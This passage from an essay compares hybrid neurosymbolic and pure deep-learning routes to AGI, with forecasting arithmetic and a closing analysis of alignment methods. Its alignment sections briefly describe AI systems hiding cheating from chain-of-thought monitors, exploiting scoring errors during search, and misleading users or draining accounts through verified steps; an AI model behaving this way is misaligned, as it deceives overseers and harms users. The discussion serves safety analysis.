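Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, gave figures to Scientific American that allow a rough comparison between a hybrid and a pure network. In her system, a network recognises objects in a scene and a symbolic algorithm answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By her estimate, a pure network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, and the hybrid needs a tenth as many. With a hundredth as many, the hybrid reaches 92%. Since the pure network can match the hybrid's 99% accuracy with ten times the data, m is about 10 here, counted in data instead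 of computation.

The same test can count against the network. In AlphaGeometry, the faster symbolic engine made the trained network unnecessary, at least on the 30 olympiad problems.

The symbolic part may become harder to replace as tasks get longer. Suppose that a task takes d steps, that all of them must be right, and that a network gets each step wrong with probability e. Its chance of finishing is

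(1 − e)^d

With e = 1%, that is 90% for ten steps and 0.004% for a thousand. A symbolic checker that catches every error and makes the network try again would keep the success rate high at either length. Without one, the network needs about a tenth of the error rate for a task ten times as long. If its error rate falls with computation as C^(−α), this takes 10^(1/α) times as much computation. For α = 0.5 that is a hundred times as much, which a rich company might pay for. For α = 0.1 it is ten billion times as much, and then the checker is necessary for every practical purpose, even if not in principle. (A reasoning model that rereads its work and catches some of its own mistakes would do better than this.)

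Removing the symbolic part after training also isn't enough, because a network like AlphaZero's has already learned from it. To find out whether a network could have reached AGI without search, researchers would have to retrain it from scratch with no search. That might cost as much as building the AGI did, so I doubt anyone will run the full test on the first AGI.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument about which parts are worth adding is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers like to build in what they know about a problem, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method based on search or learning does better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer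 vision. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and used little learning.

Sutton treats search, the symbolic part of many hybrids, as one of only two methods that seem to scale without limit. But in 2025 he told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

These views are consistent because Sutton objects to the manual crafting. He wants people to build in only methods of discovery and let the system make the discoveries. The code for a tree search is short, needs to contain nothing about go except the rules, and plays better on a faster computer. The chess rule that a bishop is worth three pawns is no better on a fast computer than on a slow one.

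DreamCoder's library largely meets this standard because the system builds the library itself. Symbolic descent would also meet the standard if Ndea gets it to work and it improves with more computation. An AGI could therefore confirm Sutton's lesson and still count against both prosaic theses.

Hand-made structure tends to fail in the way he describes. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) presents a solver modelled on human thinking, with much of its structure designed in advance. It scored 94.5% on a set of simplified puzzles and 83.1% on one-dimensional ones, where it beat GPT-4 with a tiny fraction of the computation, but it scored 3.0% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Joffe and Eliasmith call these results preliminary and still believe that hybrids are necessary to model intelligence completely. Cyc, a project begun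 in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements, now holds more than 25 million of them. Even Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist who is happy to use symbols where they help, calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

Sutton's lesson is a generalisation from history, though, and one of his own examples makes its limits less clear. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in an image. People built that in because they knew something about images. The lesson can be a reason to avoid building in a lot of human knowledge, but engineers can't use it to work out exactly how much is too much.

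### LeCun's objection and the replies

LeCun's objection concerns training. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI* he said that the training algorithm basically requires every module to be differentiable, so that errors at the output can travel back and correct earlier parameters. If a network with parameter θ produces a, and a second module turns a into b, the correction to θ depends on

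∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂b · ∂b/∂a · ∂a/∂θ

Suppose the second module is a program that rounds numbers. The network outputs 0.40, the program rounds it to 0, and the right answer was 1. Raising 0.40 to 0.41 would bring the network's output closer to 1, but the program would still return 0. The middle factor, the program's derivative, is therefore zero, so the whole product is zero and the network learns nothing.

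One reply is to make the logic smooth. IBM Research's "logical neural networks" restrict a neuron's weights so that it behaves as a logic gate. For example, a neuron could multiply two inputs by 1.5 each, add them, subtract 1.6 and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Values of at least 0.8 count as true and values of at most 0.2 count as false. Two inputs of 0.8 give 0.8, while inputs of 1 and 0.2 give 0.2, so the neuron computes "and". Gradient descent can still adjust the weights. Asim Munawar, who works on this at IBM, partly agrees with LeCun. He thinks that separate neural and symbolic systems that send each other messages are "not the right approach".

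Another reply is to store symbols as vectors. Joffe and Eliasmith represent a small dog as

SIZE ⊛ SMALL + SPECIES ⊛ DOG

where each word stands for a long list of numbers and ⊛ combines two lists into a third that resembles neither. Combining the result with the inverse of SIZE gives back roughly SMALL. The system can therefore look up a property as a database would, using nothing except operations on large vectors. That is close to what the 2015 article asked for, although the solver also uses discrete search.

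The most successful hybrids avoid sending a gradient through the symbolic part. AlphaZero's tree search gives the network a better move to imitate, and AlphaProof's network learns from whether Lean accepts a proof. Without that gradient, the training signal is coarser, because one verdict on a long attempt contains much less information about what to change than a gradient through every step would. LeCun's objection is therefore a good argument against hybrids that send a gradient through the symbolic part, but a much weaker one against hybrids as a whole.

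Chaudhuri told Communications of the ACM that symbols are still worth having because a rule can guarantee that money leaving one account always arrives in another. A network that was right 99.99% of the time would get a hundred transfers wrong in every million. This is a reason to use symbols in banking software, but an AGI wouldn't have to guarantee that it never makes a mistake, because people can't either.

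LeCun added that humans have no discrete symbols, only patterns of activity in neurons. Bengio similarly says in Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through* (2022) that people also use some kind of neural net and that deep learning should be able to reason in a human-like way. The brain shows that some network of neurons is sufficient for general intelligence, but not that gradient descent can produce one, since brains may learn quite differently. And however neurons work, people also use written symbols to do long division.

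LeCun wants networks to reason, probably by finding answers that satisfy a set of constraints. He said, "You can call this neurosymbolic if you want," which makes it hard to tell how much disagreement is left.

### Argument 3: the dispute is partly about words

1. A dispute is verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of a word.
2. People could agree about how the hybrid works and differ only over whether to call it deep learning.
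3. So the dispute about confirmation is verbal.

The first premise follows the philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes*, which uses William James's example of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

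To test a dispute, Chalmers bans the contested word and looks for a disagreement that remains and is part of the original one. If there is none, the dispute was usually verbal. Here we would have to ban "deep learning", "neurosymbolic", "paradigm" and "breakthrough". People could still disagree about questions such as these:

- Would the network have reached the same level without search if it had used a hundred times as much computation?
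- Would the search have worked with a much weaker network?
- Did people have to write down knowledge about particular subjects?
- Could a competent engineer have designed the system from work published by January 2024?

These are questions of fact, so the original dispute is not wholly verbal if it includes any of them. It clearly includes the one about computation, because an agreed answer would make one side change its position. Someone who accepted that the network alone would have stalled permanently could hardly go on saying that deep learning was enough, and someone who accepted that more computation would have replaced the search would have to stop saying that AGI needed it.

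Part of the dispute disappears if we split the contested term in two, a method Chalmers suggests. We could use "deep learning₁" for systems made only of differentiable functions and "deep learning₂" for systems in which a trained network accounts for most of the performance. Everyone can then agree that AlphaZero isn't deep learning₁ and discuss whether it is deep learning₂ by measuring how much the network contributes.

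Whether a dispute is only about words also depends on who is having it. Hinton compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine, meaning that they were bad engineering, and Marcus disagreed on the substance. LeCun and a colleague who calls his constraint-solving network neurosymbolic may not disagree. Luís Lamb, a computer scientist who works on such systems, told Communications of the ACM that disputes in the field are sometimes "too much focused on the terminology".

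### Verdicts on four imagined systems

The verdicts below allow any combination of published ideas from the January 2024 list, but require that learning happens by gradient descent. A verdict of "wrong about the first AGI" does not rule out that the favoured method could have reached AGI later.

| Imagined AGI | Broad thesis | Narrow thesis | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search: a network trained on video and robot data proposes plans, and a tree search compares them | Confirmed | Wrong about the first AGI | Gradient descent does the learning and tree search was a known addition, but the system contains no language model |
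| Program-writing model: a language model writes, runs and corrects programs for each task | Confirmed | Confirmed, if the thesis allows tools | The knowledge is in the language model, and tools that run code were on the list |
| Internal search: a reasoning model does everything in its own chain of thought | Confirmed | Confirmed | The system is a language model with further training |
| Learned symbolic model: program search finds one large program that does everything, and a network only ranked the candidates | Wrong about the first AGI | Wrong about the first AGI | Gradient descent did not produce the program that holds the knowledge |

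The verdict on guided search is the easiest to overturn. Anyone who defines deep learning as only a chain of differentiable functions would have to say that the broad thesis was wrong if the first AGI used guided search. If removing the search caused a loss that no amount of computation could make up for, the verdict in the table would still stand, because tree search was on the list. But that result would refute the stronger claim that networks need no search outside them.

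The program-writing AGI would be the most disputed case, because Marcus would call it neurosymbolic and Brockman would call it a GPT. Chollet would have a weaker claim to it than one might expect, because he no longer counts code generation and coding agents as program synthesis in Ndea's sense.

### A language model that invents its own symbols

Astra's shorthand for games may be an early step toward systems that invent their own symbolic representations and algorithms. Mao told Scientific American that she hopes for such systems, perhaps ones that invent a concept as useful as mass that people have missed. In a hypothetical case, a language model does this in every subject and reaches AGI, but becomes much worse when researchers forbid it to use its notation.

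Marcus was then right that this AGI needs symbols to think. But it learned to invent them through gradient descent, so deep learning was also sufficient to build it. These claims are compatible because the first is about how a general intelligence works and the second is about how to build one. Both prosaic theses are about building one, so this AGI would confirm both. It would also fit LeCun's view that networks don't need a special mechanism for symbols, since nobody built one in.

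Issawiki's *Prosaic AI* lists a similar possibility among the ways prosaic AGI could come about. Intelligence might depend on a simple core algorithm that nobody understands, and training a network with enough computation might find that algorithm.

The model didn't really invent its symbols, since its training text was full of algebra and computer code, but the narrow thesis has always relied on learning from human text. The verdict would be less clear if the developers had designed the notation and rewarded the model for using it. The idea would then have come from people, and it would count as an ordinary refinement only if it was on the list.

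A further difficulty arises if the model keeps what it learns in its notation. After some years it might have a library of millions of definitions and procedures, while its parameters stayed the same. Someone might then reasonably ask whether the language model or the library was the AGI.

### A small network with a large library

A hybrid could instead have the opposite proportions from the start, with a library of 10,000 functions and a small network that suggests which ones to use. If the system solves each problem by combining four functions, there are 10^16 possible combinations. If the network narrows each choice to ten functions, only 10,000 combinations remain.

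The network may be tiny, but it saves a factor of a trillion, and the system would be useless without it. But this doesn't make the system a deep learning system in the sense relevant to the theses, because they are about what does the learning.

It helps to look at what changes when the system learns something new. If it learns by finding a new function through program search and adding it to its library, gradient descent didn't do that learning. If the first AGI learned this way, the broad thesis would be wrong about it.

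This check is not quite enough, because coding agents also save scripts and notes while their parameters stay fixed. We should also delete the library and see how much the system can rebuild. A strong language model could rewrite most of its scripts within days, because its parameters contain the knowledge it used the first time. The small network would have nothing left to choose from, so the system would have to learn nearly everything again. I would therefore count the language model's library as a notebook, and the small network's library as the place where the system's intelligence is stored.

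It also matters where the functions came from. If people had written them all, as they wrote most of Cyc, the AGI would count against Sutton's lesson as well as the prosaic theses. If the system had found them itself, as DreamCoder does, the AGI would not count against Sutton's lesson. The case would be even harder to judge if a language model had written the functions but was no longer part of the system.

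### A symbolic learner designed by language models

Suppose language models, working as AI researchers, discover a form of symbolic descent that works. They build a system that learns short programs from data, contains no neural network and reaches AGI. Would deep learning then have reached AGI?

Issawiki points out that the prosaic hypothesis may mean only that *humans* will make no conceptual breakthrough before AGI, which leaves an AI free to make one. It treats the stronger claim, that there will be no breakthrough at all, as a separate hypothesis. On the weaker reading, symbolic descent would be compatible with the prosaic view because no person thought of it.

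I don't think that reading fits the definitions used so far. Christiano's condition was that the AGI should involve no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works, and an idea discovered by a machine can still be qualitatively new. The symbolic learner would therefore not be prosaic in his sense. Being designed by a deep learning system would not make it a deep learning system either, just as being designed by people did not make AlphaZero a biological brain.

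But the language models that designed the symbolic learner would have invented a new principle of learning, which is among the hardest intellectual work there is. If they could also do the rest of what people can do, they were already AGI, and the narrow thesis came true before the symbolic learner existed. The symbolic learner would then be the second AGI and would count against neither thesis.

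If the language models were brilliant at AI research but poor at much else, they would not be AGI, and both theses would be wrong about the first AGI. A defender could still say that deep learning had been enough to start the process. That would be true and important, but it is not what Brockman and Amodei have claimed.

The answer could change again depending on how much of the work humans did. If a researcher had suggested searching for the shortest program and the language models had only tried ten thousand versions of the idea, the breakthrough would be largely the researcher's. That would contradict even the weaker reading, on which humans make no conceptual breakthrough before AGI.

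## What the classification changes for forecasts and alignment research

Forecasters have to judge whether AGI will require a breakthrough before anyone has built it, and how they classify hybrids can move their forecast dates by more than a decade. The classification is less useful to alignment researchers, who mostly need to know where a system will store what it has learned.

### From a label to a date

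Suppose AGI lacks one part, and that part has the same probability p of arriving in any given year. The probability that it arrives within T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

because (1 − p)^T is the chance that every one of those years passes without it. A forecaster who thinks of the missing part as a new idea may remember how rarely such ideas turn up and choose p = 4%. That gives 34% within ten years. Another forecaster, who thinks of it as a new combination of known parts, may choose 15%, which gives 80%. The first has to wait 17 years for an even chance, and the second a little over four. (The rates are invented.)

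Both forecasters could be looking at the same project. Chollet calls a network that guides program search a new paradigm, while someone else can call it a combination of two old techniques. The name doesn't change how hard the project is, so the gap of 46 percentage points comes entirely from the vocabulary.

A better method is to estimate the yearly chance of success, p, directly. If five teams each make one serious attempt a year, and each attempt has a 3% chance of working, then p = 1 − 0.97^5, or 14%. If five more teams join, p rises to 26%, even if everybody still calls the missing part a breakthrough. A forecaster can improve this estimate by finding out how many people are working on the problem, what their latest systems can do and how much an attempt costs, and the label adds no information beyond those facts.

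It is still useful to a forecaster who has no such facts. Someone who gives even odds to the two rates would put the chance that the missing part arrives within ten years at 57%. If five years pass without it, the odds move to about 65 to 35 in favour of the slower rate.

A new idea also takes time to become a product. GPT-3 came three years after the transformer. If AGI likewise arrives three years after its missing part is found, the ten-year figures drop from 34% and 80% to 25% and 68%.

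### Short timelines without the narrow thesis

Chollet expects AGI soon, although he rejects the narrow thesis. In the June 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, he argued that language models would not lead to AGI. He estimated at the time that AGI was about ten years away, and later shortened that to about five. According to Summify, he predicted in an interview Y Combinator released in March 2026 that AGI would arrive by 2030, around the time of the sixth or seventh version of ARC-AGI. Five years from 2025 is 2030, so the last two estimates may be the same forecast.

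Reasoning models seem to have prompted Chollet's shift. According to Summify, he described their results on the first ARC-AGI puzzles as a step change, after much larger language models had stayed below 10%. In 2024, Patel had told him that even friends who believed strongly in scaling didn't think scale was all that AGI needed, but that they expected the remaining parts to be easy. Chollet replied that the remaining part, slow and deliberate reasoning, was the hard one. So both sides agreed that something was missing but disagreed about p. When o3 supplied some of what was missing within six months, Chollet had a good reason to raise his p without changing his mind about what AGI requires.

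He gives Ndea's approach only a 10 to 15% chance of success. If he thinks AGI by 2030 is at least 50% likely, most of that probability has to come from other labs, nearly all of which rely on deep learning.

Demis Hassabis, who also doubts that language models alone are enough, has shortened his forecast even faster. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 or possibly sooner in May 2026, and most recently in 2028 or 2029. In April he had named continual learning, memory and reasoning among the problems researchers still had to solve.

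These dates imply high rates. Suppose AGI needs three independent parts, each with the same annual chance p of being achieved. For an even chance of having all three within three years, p must be about 41%. If p were 15%, the chance would be 6%. Hassabis must therefore think that the problems are nearly solved, or that one advance could solve several of them. His dates may also be a little early on purpose, since he acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously.

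### What 475 researchers said

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report by 24 researchers that included a survey of 475 people, two thirds of whom worked mainly at universities. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

Journalists have interpreted this result more narrowly. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, applies it to the narrow thesis. Scientific American, evidently describing the same survey, wrote of neural networks alone, which applies it to the broad thesis. The survey's wording fits both readings and also a third, that larger versions of today's systems won't be enough, whatever those systems contain.

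It also leaves open whether hybrids count as current approaches. By March 2025, hybrids already included AlphaGo, which beat a world champion in 2016, and AlphaProof, which helped reach a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Someone who expected AGI from a much larger AlphaProof would have had to answer "likely" if "current approaches" included such systems and "unlikely" if it meant only chatbots.

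AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, and the other 38.2% said 25% or less. It is unclear what the percentage measures. In AlphaZero, the network does nearly all the arithmetic, but the tree search chooses the move, so one person could call the system 5% symbolic and another 50%. The respondents may also have meant different things by "symbolic". Only 23.7% thought a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning.

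The 61.8% also represents only about 160 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on and slightly over 55% chose reasoning. The 76% may likewise be a share of only those who chose AGI. All of them answered before reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad, and what counts as a current approach has changed a good deal since.

AAAI's panel came close to a better question when it asked, among the open problems in its chapter on reasoning, whether AGI-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods. A survey could offer that as one answer, with language models alone as another and the two combined as a third. It would then measure opinion on hybrids, although it would still need to specify whether a chatbot that runs Python counts as a combination.

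Agreeing on what current systems lack wouldn't settle when AGI will arrive either. According to The Decoder, the AAAI researchers found that current systems cannot learn continuously and lack the structured memory that people have. Hassabis names the same two problems and expects AGI by 2029.

### Why start before knowing the design

Christiano thought that alignment researchers should work on prosaic AGI even if AGI turned out not to be prosaic. He argued that whatever people build will probably use many of the same techniques, so researchers will have to deal with the problems those techniques cause.

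He also put an upper limit on how much knowing the design in advance would help. In the extreme case, every possible design needs an entirely different alignment method. Researchers who prepare only for the most likely design, which has probability q, then do useful work with probability q. If they knew the design, their work would always be useful, so knowing it would make them at most 1/q times as productive.

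Suppose the four kinds of hybrid represent the possible designs, and internal search has a probability of one half while the other three share the rest. Knowing the right kind in advance would then at most double the value of alignment research. That would be useful, but it doesn't justify delaying the research until the right kind is known. The actual gain would be smaller, because the alignment methods for the four kinds overlap.

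Timing strengthens the case. In 2016, Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, and he thought an early AGI was more likely to be prosaic. Chollet's and Hassabis's dates both fall within that window, which ends in 2031.

Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that nobody could align a prosaic AGI and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that impossibility is hard to establish because it requires ruling out every possible solution. People who share MIRI's worry might hope that explicit programs would provide the understanding that networks don't, but how much they could provide depends on what the programs do in the system.

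### Reasoning models and the programs they write

Alignment researchers now rely on methods that include training models on human feedback, reading their chain of thought, and interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's internal activity represents. All three already apply to reasoning models, so they would also apply, with the same weaknesses, to an AGI that used internal search. AAAI's panel calls today's approaches to alignment "extremely brittle", including one that steers a model with principles written in English.

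The chain of thought is useful to a reader only if it affects what the model does. ARC Prize's observations of Astra did not settle whether its symbolic notes affect what it does. Training can also make the chain of thought less informative. If developers penalise a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, gradient descent can reduce the penalty by removing either the cheating or the mention of it, and the developers may not be able to tell which.

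A program-writing model contains the same kind of network, so the three methods also apply to it. People can also inspect the programs it writes by reading them before they run, running them on a machine with no internet access and testing them. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second, but a formal proof can cover them all.

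AAAI's panel thinks that combining formal reasoning with machine learning could bring breakthroughs in AI safety. Engineers already use formal reasoning to verify chips, software and communications protocols. But someone first has to state what the program should do, and the panel's chapter on ethics and safety calls the difficulty of specifying objectives correctly the King Midas problem. For example, an engineer can write down Chaudhuri's rule about bank transfers and use software to prove that a program obeys it, but nobody has a formula for whether the customer understood the loan.

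The proof also covers only the program, not the language model's choice of which program to write next. For example, an agent could empty an account through a series of transfers, each proved correct.

### When a search maximises the score

Human feedback also carries over to guided search, since developers can train the network to score plans as people would. But the search changes the effect of the network's mistakes.

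In a comment on Christiano's essay, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout objected that reward is not the target of a system trained by reinforcement learning. He argued that reward changes how the system makes decisions during training, and that the trained system may not pursue reward at all. Christiano agreed that such a system need not be trying to get reward. In guided search, however, the score is a target by design, because ordinary software compares the plans and picks the one with the highest score.

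Suppose all the plans are equally good and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the software compares ten plans, the highest-scoring plan is overrated by 1.5 points on average, and if it compares a thousand, by 3.2. A longer search finds better plans when they exist, but it also finds more of the plans that the network misjudges.

In return, the search leaves a record of every plan it compared and every score, which engineers can inspect. They can also add a rule that discards any plan with a forbidden action. The rule works if the system describes actions in terms that the rule mentions, such as "open valve 3", but fails if the harm comes from a combination of actions that nobody listed. Engineers would still need interpretability to find out why a plan got its score, because the score comes from the network.

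### If the knowledge is a program

Current alignment methods apply least well to a learned symbolic model. If a network only ranked candidate programs during learning, interpreting the network would explain which programs the search tried first, but not what the finished system does. There may be no chain of thought to read. Training on human feedback would also have to work differently, because the finished program has no network parameters for gradient descent to adjust.

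The human judgements could still be used as data. A symbolic learner could look for the shortest program that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Suppose it has 1,000 comparisons and needs about ten bits to note each exception. The rule "people prefer the longer answer" might take 20 bits and get 300 comparisons wrong, for a total of about 3,000 bits. The rule "people prefer the true answer" might get only 100 wrong, but spelling out how to recognise a true answer could take 50,000 bits. The learner would choose the length rule, which is the kind of easily measured substitute that worried Christiano in 2016.

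If the learner's library already has a function that checks facts, the rule about truth might take only 30 bits. Its total would then be about 1,030 bits, and the learner would choose it. So human feedback might work on a symbolic learner whose library already contained a lot of knowledge about the world. Language models also need pre-training before feedback.

In return, people should be able to read the result. Chollet thinks that AGI might be fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large knowledge base, according to Summify. A few programmers could read that much code in a week. The knowledge base would be harder to read. At ten seconds a statement, eight hours a day, one person would need about 24 years to read all of Cyc. Cyc's writers used familiar terms, but a search for the shortest program might invent thousands of unnamed concepts, each defined in terms of others.

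Explicit code would still allow repairs that are difficult in a network. If engineers found a function that helped the system mislead its users, they could delete it and list every function that called it. They would then have to stop the system from relearning it from the same data.
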